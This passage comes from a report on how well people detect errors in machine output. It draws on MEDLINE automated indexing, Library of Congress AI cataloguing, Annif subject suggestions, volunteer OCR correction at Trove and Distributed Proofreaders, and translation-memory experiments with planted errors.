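The same method can't find an article about apple trees that lacks the heading *Malus*, because a search for that heading doesn't retrieve it. A user has to find the article another way, such as by a word in its title, and then read its headings. Occasionally a wrong heading leads someone to a missing one. "Tackling metastasis", an editorial in *Nature Cancer*, had the headings *Football* and *Athletic Performance* and none for cancer. A colleague pointed this out to Wilson, and the headings were still uncorrected in May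 2025, more than three years after publication.

The library had also tuned the rule-based system for precision over recall. Staff said they would rather add fewer terms and be more certain of them. This leaves fewer wrong terms for users to notice but more omissions they can't see, so complaints could become rarer even if the indexing became less complete.

### The neural system

The rule-based system mainly matched words to headings and then applied hundreds of rules. For instance, "patients" normally triggered *Humans*, but not in a veterinary journal. The neural system has no hand-written rules of this kind. The library trained it on millions of articles from 2007 to 2022. It uses an article's title, abstract, journal name and dates to estimate how likely each heading is to apply. It can therefore recognise "hip fractures" in "fractures of the femur and hip", and sometimes predict a topic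 that appears only in the full article.

The library compared the two systems on about 40,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022, treating the human indexing as correct. Overall F1 was 74% for the neural system and 58% for the older one, and for check tags it was 87% and 62%. In a slightly smaller test, precision hardly changed, from 74% to 76%, but recall rose from 49% to 72%. So the neural system improved mainly by leaving out fewer headings, and missing headings were the main fault in the 2025 audit.

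Staff also asked indexers to use the full text of 185 articles to review the headings on which the neural system and the human record differed. The indexers considered almost two thirds of the headings that only the system had assigned to be as good as the original indexing or better, and only 12% to be wrong. They judged that the system should have assigned almost two thirds of the headings it had omitted. After crediting the system where these judgements favoured it, the library put its precision at 92% and its recall at 70%.

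The precision figure may be somewhat too high, because the indexers were judging headings already in front of them, and a plausible heading is easy to accept. The recall figure could also be too high, because a concept that both the system and the original indexer overlooked would have produced no disagreement to examine.

Less outside evidence exists on the neural system, but so far it suggests that the system assigns few wrong headings. The system had indexed 82 of Wilson's 1,705 apple records, all of them correctly. (Giustini and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 135 errors to the neural system.) At the 5% error rate that Wilson found among articles published in 2024, the chance of getting all 82 right would be only about 1.5%. Epp, Askin and Ostapyk returned to the human-study filter in *Still a filtering failure?* (2025), and Giustini and colleagues report that the neural system distinguished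 human from animal studies significantly more accurately than its predecessor.

Missing headings remain a problem, at least for study designs. *Study Design Indexing in Transition*, a 2026 preprint, compared the library's indexing with a separate model's for articles from 2016, indexed by people, and from 2025, indexed automatically. For each of several designs, two annotators independently read 100 articles that the library had not assigned to that design, chosen because the model had done so most confidently. For case reports, case-control studies and cross-sectional studies, 86% to 100% of these articles did have the design. These percentages are not an overall error rate, because the articles were extreme cases of disagreement. But the method can find missing headings without relying on a searcher happening to notice them.

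A repeat of the 2025 audit is under way. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, describe a plan to test a large random sample of the neural system's records. This time the screeners will agree on an article's concepts before comparing them with the headings. Amar-Zifkin and Landry had no results to report in June 2026.

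### What is left to measure it against

The library's figure of 74% depends on a supply of human-indexed articles that has largely stopped. The BioASQ competition, which used the same supply, ran its last indexing round in 2022. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of BioASQ 2022*, report that the organisers discarded the final test set of 28 articles because the library had indexed all of them automatically, which left no human indexing to score against.

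Scoring a program against records it wrote inflates its score. Krithara and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.99 for the rule-based system on automatically indexed journals, where staff reviewed only a small sample. They call this a "false boost" and consider scores from after April 2022 not comparable with earlier ones. Where indexers reviewed every record using the abstract, F1 was about 0.88. Against human indexing, it was 0.58. Although the articles differed, most of the gap between 0.58 and 0.99 must reflect how little people changed rather than better indexing by the program.

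The remaining human records have faults besides the influence of the program's earlier suggestions. Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Issues regarding the Indexing of Publication Types and Study Designs*, point out that a perfect indexing system would score below 100% against these records, because every correction of a human error would count as a mistake. They had earlier estimated that human indexers missed only about 3% of randomised trials, but they also found that 46.7% of articles tagged *Adaptive Clinical Trial* did not have that design. They know of no published figures on how consistently the library's indexers work, although an older study by Funk and Reid (1983) does provide some.

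The agreement between indexers in that study converts to an F1 of about 0.71, and the neural system has now reached 0.74. This does not prove that the system indexes better than a person, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of terms, and because a program that has learned the average habits of many indexers can agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another. With the system already at this level, further gains on this test would be hard to interpret, since they could come from better indexing or from closer imitation of what indexers used to do.

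The test articles are also getting older. The library adds new headings every year, and an article from 2020 can't test whether the system uses a heading from 2025 correctly. The system can't learn the new heading from old records either. Staff said in 2024 that the system needs many examples of articles with and without a new term, which they could no longer supply because people no longer index in large numbers. For the time being they handled new terms with word matching and rules, much as the old system did. Krithara and colleagues describe a plan for curators to index small sets of articles by hand to provide examples, and staff were also considering help from other AI systems. If another AI produces the examples, people will need to check them, or its mistakes will become part of the training data.

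In 2024 the library had not set a score below which it would act, because staff did not expect performance to decline. Medicine changes, though, even if the system itself does not get worse. Krithara and colleagues attribute the near standstill in BioASQ scores during 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which abruptly changed what the literature was about. If a similar change happened today, a score measured on a fixed set of articles from 2017 to 2022 would not reflect it.

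Smalheiser and colleagues propose new test sets as a better benchmark for important publication types and designs. Two annotators would work independently from written definitions, and a third would settle their differences. The daily random sample could serve a similar purpose if curators indexed those articles before seeing the program's output. Either approach needs people who can index an article from scratch. The library's present curators are experienced, but their successors may have had little practice at indexing, a problem Bainbridge predicted for process plants.

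## Library cataloguers reviewing machine-made book records

The medical indexers in the previous two sections assigned only subject terms. A library cataloguer also records a book's title, author, publisher, date and identifying numbers. A reviewer can check most of these facts in seconds, but has to understand the book to check its subject headings. The Library of Congress has been testing machine-made drafts of such records since 2022, and a Finnish university has used machine-suggested subjects since 2017. Both have published figures on how often the machine and people agree, but those figures don't show what share of the machine's errors the reviewers caught.

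### What is on the title page and what is not

The Library of Congress's *Toward Piloting Computational Description Final Presentation* includes a sample record for *TV Socialism*, a 2016 book by Aniko Imre from Duke University Press. The record is in MARC, a format that gives each piece of information a numbered field. A cataloguer checks the title, publisher and ISBN against the title page and copyright page, where the right answers are visible, as they are in scanned newspapers.

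The cataloguer also has to work out which of several authors with the same name wrote the book, because libraries use a single authorised form of each person's name. Birth dates, middle names and professions help, but the ebook may not give them.

The sample record includes the subject heading *Television and politics—Europe, Eastern*, although the book's title does not mention Eastern Europe. The words of a heading need not appear anywhere in a book. To choose headings, the cataloguer reads the introduction or the publisher's summary and looks at how the library catalogued similar books, and usually picks fewer than five. Abigail Potter, who leads the experiments with Caroline Saccucci, told Weinryb-Grohsgal in *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* that there are about 450,000 possible subjects.

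Experienced cataloguers at the library review their own records, and only trainees have a mentor check theirs. If an experienced cataloguer accepts a wrong heading from a machine draft, it will probably go into the catalogue without anyone else checking it.

### How the machines scored, field by field

In the first phase, from 2022 to 2023, a contractor tested five open-source systems by comparing their output for about 23,000 ebooks with the records cataloguers had already made. The library set a target F1 of 95%. The second phase, from 2023 to 2024, focused on large language models.

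| Field | Agreement with the human record |
|---|---|
| Library of Congress control number | Above 95% |
| Title and author | 65–80%, about 85% or above 95%, depending on the document |
| Date | 50% or less |
| Genre | Below 30% |
| Subject headings | 35% for the best subject-indexing tool, 26% for language models |

Three Library of Congress sources give conflicting figures for titles and authors. *Exploring Computational Description Final Presentation* gives 65–80% as typical for titles, names and publication details. The executive summary of *Exploring Computational Description* gives over 95%, and the web page of the same name gives about 85%. Saccucci told Weinryb-Grohsgal that only the control number reached the target, which makes the lower figures more believable. Different scoring rules may explain some of the gap, since a title without its subtitle could count as right or wrong.

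The subject scores are much worse, but, as in medical indexing, a second person's headings would often have failed to match the record too. The first-phase presentation cites research in which expert cataloguers agreed exactly on subjects only 30–50% of the time. When cataloguers reviewed the first phase's suggestions, they judged many of the headings that did not match the record to be acceptable. *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026) reports that, according to one person at the library, staff were still deciding whether a relevant heading was good enough or had to match exactly.

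The test could also have made the models look better than they would on new books. *Assessing Machine Learning for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (Saccucci and Potter, 2025) reports that more than half of the ebooks came from the Cataloging in Publication programme, in which the library catalogues a book before it comes out and the publisher prints the result, usually including the subject headings, on the copyright page. Some of the answers may therefore have been in the text that the models read. The library listed this as an open question at the end of the second phase. Books from the uncatalogued backlog would often have no such printed record to copy.

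It is also hard to tell from these scores whether the models improved, because the second phase set a harder task. The models had to produce complete MARC records from whole ebooks, rather than extract values from fragments as in the first phase. Accuracy approached or exceeded 80% for most fields but was lower for subjects. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

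### What cataloguers thought of the suggestions

About 12 cataloguers took part in the testing, according to Schumann and colleagues. In the first phase they tried one prototype that suggested subject headings and another that suggested authorised names. They liked having the MARC record beside the suggestions, seeing the official entry for each heading or name, and seeing where a predicted name appeared in the text. They were less keen on the machine's summaries, which some found too long. They had mixed opinions on the quality of the suggestions.

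In the second-phase prototype, a language model further trained on library records drafted the whole record. A search program then listed the official headings closest in meaning to each predicted heading. Cataloguers marked the subject suggestions as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and wrote about 250 comments on the ones they considered wrong. They often complained that the parts of a heading were in the wrong order, that a subdivision appeared without its main heading, or that a term was in the wrong MARC field. Other complaints concerned meaning, such as a heading that lacked a place it needed or named a place that only part of the book was about.

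These ratings do not measure what share of errors cataloguers catch. The cataloguers knew their task was to judge the suggestions, and they would probably look less closely when working through a backlog. No comparison group catalogued the same books without suggestions.

The second-phase presentation gives no timings, so there are only opinions on whether review is faster than cataloguing from scratch. One person Schumann and colleagues interviewed thought AI might make more work for a while. A commenter on the Weinryb-Grohsgal interview, who had taken part in an AI experiment, expected correcting a record with few errors to save time. Both could be right, because a draft with a good title and poor subjects saves typing but leaves the cataloguer to work out the subjects, which is the slowest part of the job.

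A cataloguer writing in *Musings on Artificial Intelligence and Subject Cataloging* gives a reason to analyse a book before looking at an AI tool's suggested headings. The cataloguer worked in that order and suspected that seeing the suggestions first would have led to exploring fewer options and made the analysis "too superficial". This is one person's guess about their own behaviour, but it describes an error of omission, which rating the suggested headings would not reveal.

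The library has since decided that cataloguers must review machine output before publication, because no tool is good enough to run by itself. It began a third phase in August 2024. According to meeting notes from ai4lam (2024), a network for AI in libraries, archives and museums, the models would work from publishers' prepublication files, and cataloguers would review the drafts in an editor for BIBFRAME, a newer record format. The project was still an experiment in August 2025, when Saccucci and Potter (2025), in *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, reported accuracy of up to 99% for titles and authors but still below 50% for subjects and genre. More recent models still need review. Han (2026), in *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?*, tested several at two points in time and found that all of them made errors in MARC fields.

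### Checking headings against the official list

A language model can write a heading that looks official but does not exist. Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, propose checking AI-generated headings against the Library of Congress Linked Data Service, an online version of the official lists, and combining this with human review. A program looks up each suggested heading, keeps it if it is on the lists, and otherwise flags it or offers the nearest official heading.

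Here is how such a check might handle five suggestions for *TV Socialism*. The second and last come from the library's sample record, and the others are invented.

| Suggested heading | Check against the list | Suitable for the book? |
|---|---|---|
| *Television socialism* | Fails, no such heading | No |
| *Television broadcasting—History—20th century—Europe, Eastern* | Each part passes, but the place should come before *History* | Yes, once reordered |
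| *Television broadcasting—Europe, Western* | Passes | No, wrong region |
| *Television programs* | Passes | Too broad without a place |
| *Television and politics—Europe, Eastern* | Passes | Yes |

The program can reject *Television socialism* without any information about the book, and with rules for the order of subdivisions it could also repair the second heading. It can't detect the wrong region, because *Europe, Western* is a valid place name. A cataloguer in a hurry might miss that error too, since the title doesn't show where the book is set.

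The cataloguer in *Musings on Artificial Intelligence and Subject Cataloging* ran into both problems. The AI tool suggested headings with *Myanmar* instead of the authorised form, *Burma*, which a lookup can correct. The cataloguer was more worried that the tool's main subject was one they had already considered and rejected as irrelevant to the book, a problem that no lookup would have found.

A validity check therefore changes the reviewer's job. Suppose a batch of drafts has 100 wrong headings, of which 60 do not exist and 40 are real headings that don't suit their books. Without the check, a cataloguer spots 57 of the nonexistent headings and 20 of the unsuitable ones, and misses 23. With it, the 60 nonexistent headings are removed before the cataloguer starts. If the cataloguer again spots 20 of the other 40, 20 errors remain. The cataloguer has 57 fewer headings to remove, but the catalogue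 has only 3 fewer errors. The cataloguer's detection rate has dropped from 77% to 50%, even though they are just as careful.

The small gain is also easy to lose. If the cataloguer sees that every heading has passed a check, reviews them a little less carefully, and spots 16 unsuitable headings instead of 20, 24 errors remain, one more than with no check. This is a reason to label a heading "exists in LCSH" (the Library of Congress Subject Headings) instead of showing a tick, which a reviewer could take to mean that the heading is correct.

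Automatic replacement can also hide errors. If a program silently swaps a nonexistent heading for the nearest real one, the result is sometimes right, as with *Burma*, but sometimes the swap turns an obvious error into a plausible one and removes the clue that the machine had analysed the book incorrectly. The Library of Congress prototype avoided this by letting the cataloguer choose from candidate official headings.

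### Finnish suggestions since 2017

Annif, a tool from the National Library of Finland, chooses subjects from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't invent them. Reviewers in Finland have worked with its suggestions for years, and in 2020 the library launched Finto AI, a public service based on Annif. Annif was also the subject-indexing tool that scored 35% in the American experiment.

A librarian there, interviewed for *AI-Supported Automated Subject Indexing and Metadata Management with Annif and Finto AI* (Schumann and Mergel, 2026), said the suggestions had become more accurate on basic matters but had always contained "hidden mistakes". The librarian worried most about adding wrong headings without noticing, and expected less experienced users to find them harder to spot. Schumann and Mergel conclude that the library's expertise allows staff to detect mistakes immediately, but this interview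 suggests that staff may miss plausible ones.

In the interviews, librarians also describe reading the summary and thinking of headings before asking the tool for suggestions, as the American cataloguer did. One uses it only some of the time, because checking unfamiliar headings takes too long, and mainly for material outside their own expertise. A second opinion is most welcome on such material, but wrong suggestions are also hardest to recognise there.

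The closest thing to a long-term measurement comes from the University of Jyväskylä, where Annif suggests subjects when students upload a thesis. The student accepts or rejects the suggestions and can add other subjects, and a librarian later corrects the result. *Annif and Finto AI* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2022) uses the system's log of suggested and chosen subjects to compare the suggestions with the students' choices and with the final subjects, across several versions of Annif between 2017 and 2021. Agreement with both rose markedly after the first prototype and slightly after that.

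Suominen and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions became more acceptable. As with MEDLINE, agreement would also rise if people checked less. Some of the improvement was probably real, because Annif's scores also generally rose on separate test collections, including one of Jyväskylä theses from 2010 to 2017, most of which students had uploaded before Annif could influence them. Each thesis also has a different student, so the reviewers in the log change over time, except perhaps the librarians.

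In a 2019 test, 48 participants, mostly librarians and information specialists, rated subjects for 50 documents on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing where the subjects came from. Subjects from Annif's best version usually scored about 3, while those chosen by people working without it scored between 3.5 and 4. Suominen said in a talk on the test that participants rejected significantly more of the machine's suggestions. Subjects that lay people chose with Annif's help scored between the machine's and those that people chose alone. The suggestions may have lowered the quality of the indexers' choices towards that of the machine's, but the two groups of indexers may also have differed in other ways. Annif has changed since then, so the test would need repeating.

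Staff at the German National Library have also rated random samples of machine-assigned headings on a four-step scale from "very useful" to "wrong" (Moedden, 2017). Repeating these ratings over the years would track the quality of the machine's headings, but not how well people correct them.

The Jyväskylä log could come closer to measuring that. For each version of Annif, the university could calculate what share of the suggestions that librarians removed from the final record the students had already rejected. This would give a rough detection rate for students, assuming the librarians' judgement is correct. Measuring the librarians as well would require blind re-indexing, as with MEDLINE's curated records.

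## Volunteers correcting scanned text, and what a second reader adds

Missed errors are easier to count in scanned text than in subject headings, because anyone can check the transcript against the page image. A few volunteer projects have measured what their reviewers missed this way, but the largest, Australia's Trove, has mainly counted how much its volunteers correct.

### Nonsense words, real words and numbers

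Holley explains that OCR software divides a page into blocks, lines, words and characters. It compares the shape of each character with stored patterns and makes a best guess. It may then look up the whole word in a dictionary and, if it finds a match, give the letters a higher confidence score. Faded print, stains and curved pages lead to wrong guesses.

A reader can spot a non-word such as "tlie" without looking at the image. But when the wrong letters spell another word, the software's dictionary check raises its confidence in the mistake. Distributed Proofreaders' *The Life of a P3 Diehard* gives the example of "carriage", which becomes "carnage" when the software reads "ri" as "n". Errors in numbers are even harder to spot, because almost any string of digits is possible. If £15 becomes £75, neither a dictionary nor a good knowledge of English will help.

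*Crowdsourcing the OCR Ground Truth of a German and French Cultural Heritage* (Clematide, Furrer and Volk, 2018) estimates how common real-word errors are. Volunteers corrected the nineteenth-century yearbooks of the Swiss Alpine Club. About 19% of the distinct words they corrected were real words that occurred elsewhere in the yearbooks. For example, the software misread "liessen" ("let") as "Hessen", a German state. The true share is probably higher, since the estimate includes only errors that somebody noticed.

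### Trove: 500 million lines and no detection rate

The National Library of Australia began public correction in July 2008 without publicity or moderation, and about 1,200 people corrected 700,000 lines in the first twelve weeks. By July 2024 the total number of corrected lines had passed 500 million, according to Trove (2024).

Even so, volunteers have worked on only a small part of the archive. GLAM Workbench's *Corrections of OCRd text in Trove's newspapers* counts 249.8 million articles, of which 6.38% have at least one corrected line. If errors were spread evenly across articles, fixing every error in those corrected articles would have removed only about 6% of the errors in the archive.

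Volunteers choose articles that interest them, which are not always the ones with the most errors. About 74% of family notices have at least one correction, compared with 3% of advertisements. In one small newspaper, *The Weekly Advance*, two thirds of articles contain "tbe", a common misreading of "the", but only 4% have any correction. As with MEDLINE since 2022, the remaining errors depend at least as much on what people check as on how well they check it.

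A few volunteers do a large share of the correcting. Clematide and colleagues report that Trove had about 46,000 registered users at the end of 2016, and that the top ten had corrected almost 10% of all lines. At the California Digital Newspaper Collection, a smaller archive, the top ten had corrected 54.5%. Trove's leading corrector, John Warren, had corrected over 2.5 million lines when Trove interviewed its top volunteers in May 2014. By June 2022 he had corrected over 7 million, according to Trove's *Seven million milestones* (2022). That is an average of about 1,500 lines a day for eight years, mostly in notices of births, deaths and marriages.

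These figures measure volume, and the library does not seem to have published an audit that gives a detection rate. Trove also has no way to mark an article as finished. A line that a volunteer has read and found correct looks the same as one that nobody has read, so the counts can't show how much text people have checked.

They also cannot show whether a fast volunteer is careless. The National Library of Australia (2025) released complaints about Trove, including one about a user who made 2,000 corrections in "an hour or two", which is one every two to four seconds. *Crowdsourcing the world's cultural heritage* (Zarndt, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) reports that the library assumes 15 seconds a line when it values its volunteers' labour. The library replied to the complaint that everyone has their own method and that it would look into the user's recent activity. The user may have been fixing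 one obvious letter per line, but only a comparison with the page images would show what they had missed.

Such a comparison could also show whether a corrector's detection rate changes over time. Very few reviewers in any trade have done the same task for as long as Trove's top correctors. Trove can undo corrections, so it presumably keeps the earlier text. A researcher could sample lines that one person corrected in 2010, 2015 and 2020, check them against the images and calculate a detection rate for each year. The sampled newspapers would need to be similar across the three years, because print quality affects the number and kind of errors the software makes.

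### Two projects that checked their volunteers' work

Zarndt and colleagues measured the accuracy of text before and after correction by the most active volunteers at the California collection. The least accurate of these volunteers raised the share of correct characters from 86.5% to 98.3%, removing about 87% of the errors. Four others left no errors in the sample.

These results are encouraging but rough. The accuracy figures for the uncorrected text are based on 176 lines from seven newspapers, about 25 from each. For one newspaper, the *California Farmer*, the paper gives the corrected accuracy as both 99.8% and 98.3%, so volunteers removed either 99% or 87% of its errors. Zarndt and colleagues did not test occasional volunteers, who may do worse. They also quote Holley's range of 71% to 98% as the accuracy of Trove's uncorrected text, although Holley labels those figures as the software's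 confidence in its own output.

The Swiss project measured this better. Its volunteers corrected about 21,000 pages in seven months of 2014. Two proofreaders then independently checked a random sample of about 25,000 words against the page images, and between them found 72 words still wrong. From this sample, Clematide and colleagues estimate that about 22,500 wrong characters remained in the yearbooks' running text. Volunteers had changed about 141,600 characters. If every change was a correction, they had removed 86% of the errors.

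Most of the errors they missed were small, such as a missing comma or accent. Some were nonsense words that closely resembled the right one, such as "Clnbhütte" for "Clubhütte", because readers can see the word they expect and miss a visible error. The project also coloured words blue where the OCR software reported low confidence, but these ratings were too unreliable to help much.

### Three readers in succession

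Distributed Proofreaders, founded in 2000, prepares out-of-copyright books for the free ebook library Project Gutenberg. One volunteer corrects a page against its scan, another checks the result, and usually a third checks it again before two rounds of formatting. Volunteers need experience and must pass quizzes on the guidelines to work in the later rounds.

Some of the volunteers measured how well this works. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Tests* describes a 150-page book that had 274 errors after scanning, not counting hyphens, dashes and other errors that software can mostly fix. The first round of proofreading removed about three quarters of the errors and left 73. The second removed 55 of those, and the third removed 9 of the remaining 18. The three rounds caught about 97% of the errors.

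The volunteers also sent a copy of the first-round text through two more rounds that were open to beginners. This left 10 errors, compared with 9 after the restricted rounds. For this book, rereading the text helped a great deal, and the readers' qualifications hardly mattered. One volunteer objected that the result might have been different if the count had included end-of-line hyphens, which can stop a search from finding a word.

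An audit of 1,241 pages from other books that had finished proofreading found 100 significant errors, or about one every 12 pages. Easy and average books that had skipped the third round had one error every 17 pages, and average books that had been through it had one every 16. The two groups were not strictly comparable, but the third round had no obvious benefit. French books did worst, with more than one error every 6 pages, mostly in accented letters. These are minimum figures, because the auditors will have missed some errors too.

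Another analysis, of 23,552 pages, compared volunteers with different amounts of experience.

| Pages the volunteer had proofread | Pages on which the next round still made a change |
|---|---|
| 1–99 | 71% |
| 100–999 | 40% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 44% |
| 10,000 or more | 49% |

The volunteer who compiled these figures calls them the share of errors missed, but they were calculated by counting pages. Beginners did worst, and volunteers did not do better after their first thousand pages. The compiler had predicted that the most prolific volunteers would miss more because they worked faster, but had no timings to confirm it. The prolific volunteers may also have taken on harder books, and some of the later changes were probably trivial. The beginners' figure comes from only 291 pages. The table also compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone improved or got worse over the years.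 The compiler concluded that experience was too weak a predictor to use on its own.

Volunteers found a smaller share of the errors when there were fewer of them, and this is the finding that matters most as machines improve. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* offers two explanations. A larger share of the errors in a clean text may be hard to spot, and readers who rarely find any may get bored and stop looking closely.

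The data support the first explanation without ruling out the second. According to Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Miscellaneous Analysis*, letter changes were typical of the first round, while third-round readers more often added a space after a full stop or changed a full stop to a comma or the reverse. To test for boredom, the project could plant ordinary letter errors in clean pages and see whether volunteers find as many of them as they do in messy pages.

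The volunteers also suspected that people who read enough clean pages will eventually start to see errors that aren't there. If so, extra rounds would at some point add as many errors as they removed. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Perpetual P1* describes an experiment that looks for that point by sending books through the first proofreading round ten times in a row.

### Estimating the errors that two readers both missed

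When readers work in succession, nobody knows how many errors remain. If two people read the same text separately, their results can provide an estimate. The mathematician George Pólya published this method in "Probabilities in Proofreading" in 1976, and Distributed Proofreaders adopted it.

Suppose reader A finds 40 errors, reader B finds 36, and 30 of these are the same. B found 30 of A's 40, or 75%. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, then B's 36 errors are 75% of the total, and the total is 48. In general:

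estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ errors in common

In this example, the estimated total is 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48 errors. The two readers found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 different errors, so about 2 remain. The method also gives each reader's detection rate, 83% for A and 75% for B, without planted errors or an answer key.

The formula gives a plausible answer for the Swiss audit. Clematide and colleagues do not report how many errors each proofreader found, but their measure of agreement implies that both found about 41 of the 72 wrong words and each found about 15 more alone. The formula then suggests that both missed another 5 or 6, which fits the guess in the paper of no more than a handful. It also suggests that each proofreader found only about 73% of the errors the volunteers had left, even though they were checking short snippets for an audit.

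The 150-page book allows a partial test of the formula. Two groups of volunteers separately did a second round on the same first-round text. Each group found 55 errors, including 40 that both found, so the formula predicts 5 or 6 errors that neither found. The list of known errors contains 3 that both missed, and the person analysing the book noticed two more errors. *Confidence in Page Tests* gives the true number as about three times the estimate, but it appears to count all 18 errors that one group missed, including 15 that the other group found.

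The formula assumes that the readers' misses are independent, meaning that an error A missed is no harder for B to find than any other. Suppose the text in the first example has 20 more errors that neither reader can see. A still finds 40 and B finds 36, with 30 in common. The estimate of remaining errors is still 2, but the true number is 22. A's real detection rate is 40 out of 68, or 59%, not the estimated 83%.

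The same problem arises when some errors are just harder to find than others. Suppose a text has 40 easy errors, which each reader finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 30% of the time. On average, each reader finds 42 errors, and about 34 of these are found by both. The formula predicts that about 2 errors remain, but about 10 do. A large overlap between two readers may therefore mean that both are thorough, or that both find mostly the easy errors.

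The estimate can also be too high. If one reader is good at catching errors in names and the other at catching errors in punctuation, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will predict many more errors than there are. Over-editing has the same effect, since two readers seldom make the same unnecessary change.

### When both readers start from the same draft

Two readers are more likely to miss the same error when they correct the same machine draft. Suppose a newspaper notice lists a cargo of 340 bales and the OCR software reads 840. Both readers see a sensible number and move on. If they had each typed the notice from the image without a draft, they would have had to read the first digit themselves. One of them might have typed it wrongly, but probably not both, and comparing the two versions would have shown the difference. Comparing the corrected drafts doesn't reveal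 the error, because both started with 840 and neither reader changed it.

Typing everything twice can produce very accurate text. Clematide and colleagues cite a check of the German Text Archive, a collection of historical texts typed twice independently. The check found 830 errors in 9.9 million characters, or fewer than 1 in 10,000. The volunteer-corrected Swiss yearbooks had about 7 in 10,000. The texts were different and double typing is expensive, so these error rates do not show which method is better value.

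Hansen and colleagues (2013) made a more direct comparison of the two ways of using a second person, in a field experiment at the genealogy organisation FamilySearch. In the usual procedure, two volunteers transcribed each historical record independently and a third settled any disagreements. In the alternative, a second volunteer reviewed the first one's transcription. Review was significantly faster but less accurate for some fields. The result may not carry over to transcriptions drafted by software, because software makes different errors from people and reviewers may trust it more or less than they trust another volunteer.

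Two machines can also make the same mistake. reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to block automated visitors, asked people to type words from scanned documents. It chose words that two OCR programs had read differently, so a word that both had misread in the same way never reached a person. This did little harm. In a sample of 50 *New York Times* articles that Clematide and colleagues cite, the finished text had 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary OCR. Shared misreadings therefore affected fewer than 1% of words, so the programs evidently made mostly different mistakes.

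The Swiss audit has the same weakness as other reviews of a shared draft. Both proofreaders had the volunteers' text beside the image, so they and the volunteers could all have missed a wrong number or a plausible wrong name. The true detection rate may therefore be somewhat below 86%. To find out, someone would have to type a sample of the yearbooks from the images alone and compare it with the corrected text.

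### Correction by language models

Researchers now also use language models to correct OCR text. The model replaces a garbled word with whatever best fits the surrounding words, much as it would fill in a blank. This can fix errors that are themselves real words, such as "scam" in "coal scam", because "seam" fits much better.

Correcting OCR text with a language model can turn a visible error into a hidden one. Suppose a death notice is for a Mrs Marlin, and the OCR software produces "Mar1in", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A volunteer would notice the digit and look at the page. A language model might change the word to "Martin", a more common surname, and then nothing in the text looks wrong. The notice still won't appear in a search for Marlin, and it will mislead people looking for a Martin family. Newer translation systems create a similar problem when they produce fluent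 sentences with the wrong meaning.

The usual measure of OCR quality does not register this difference. It is the character error rate:

character error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ characters in the correct text

"Mar1in" and "Martin" each have one wrong character out of six, so they get the same score, but a reviewer is far more likely to catch the first. A model could therefore lower a collection's error rate while making the remaining errors harder to find. Some recent studies also test whether software can still identify the right names of people and places in the corrected text.

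Models can also introduce errors by modernising text that was already correct. OCR software with a built-in dictionary sometimes does this. In the Swiss yearbooks, it replaced the old French spelling "complétement" with the modern "complètement", and volunteers had to change it back. A model trained mostly on modern text is probably even more likely to produce the modern form.

For most of Trove, though, the alternative to a language model is no correction, since volunteers have never corrected 94% of the articles. A model that fixed most of the garbled words there would help people searching the archive, even if it got some names wrong. Wrong names are a greater danger in family notices, where names matter most and volunteers already do much of the work. For those notices, the site could keep the original OCR text and highlight every word the model had changed. A volunteer would then see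 that "Martin" had been "Mar1in" and know to check the page.

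## Translators tested with planted errors

Translation memory software suggests stored sentences to translators and shows whether each is an exact match and, if not, which words differ. Researchers have planted errors in these suggestions, and more recently in machine translations, and counted how many the translators corrected. These experiments therefore provide a detection rate, which the MEDLINE and Trove records can't, but each one tested its translators on a single occasion.

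### Exact matches and what they pay

A translation memory stores text in segments, usually sentences, headings or list items. Even an exact match may offer a translation that was wrong from the start or doesn't suit the new context. For example, "Order" on a web page is *Bestellung* in German if it is a heading but *Bestellen* if it is a button. *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora*, a study of memories from two software companies, found "Camera button" with two different German translations, *Kameraknopf* and *Kamera-Schaltfläche*. If a translator accepts a wrong suggestion, the software stores it again, and the next translator also receives it as an exact match.

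Clients often pay the full rate for new segments, part of it for fuzzy matches, and a small fee or nothing for exact matches, according to *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora*. Translation memories save time. In *Quantifying the Influence of MT Output in the Translators’ Performance*, Zampieri and Vela (2014) timed 15 novice translators, who averaged 2 minutes 22 seconds per segment without a memory and 1 minute 7 seconds with one. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the translators always worked without a memory first.

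Paying nothing for exact matches, however, makes sense only if nobody needs to check them. If a manual has 500 exact matches and comparing each one with the source takes 15 seconds, a translator who checks them all does about two hours of unpaid work. That is an obvious reason to skip the checks, but none of the experiments below varied the pay, so they can't show how much it affects detection.

### Bowker's three groups and Ford's follow-up

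In a pilot study published in 2005, Lynne Bowker gave three groups of translation students the same text and 40 minutes to translate it. One group had no translation memory, one had a good memory, and one had a memory with planted errors that Bowker did not mention. According to Ford's summary in *Can you trust a TM?* (2016), the students without a memory translated fairly well but more slowly than the others. Those with the faulty memory were fast, but they left some of the planted errors in and produced a worse translation.

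Since the students without a translation memory coped with the text, the third group's errors probably reflect automation bias rather than a difficult text. According to Zampieri and Vela's summary, Bowker concluded that translators under time pressure tend not to be critical enough of the software's suggestions. But every group had the same 40 minutes, so the pilot can't show that time pressure caused the errors.

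Ford repeated the third condition with more people and more languages. The source was a short text about Office subscriptions from Microsoft's website, which Microsoft had already translated. Ford left the translations alone and altered the English stored beside them. In one stored sentence, "are not automatically updated" became "are automatically updated", while the translation kept its "not". When the altered sentence came up in the test, the software reported an exact match and offered a translation with the opposite meaning. This method let Ford plant the same errors in every language without writing a convincing mistake in each.

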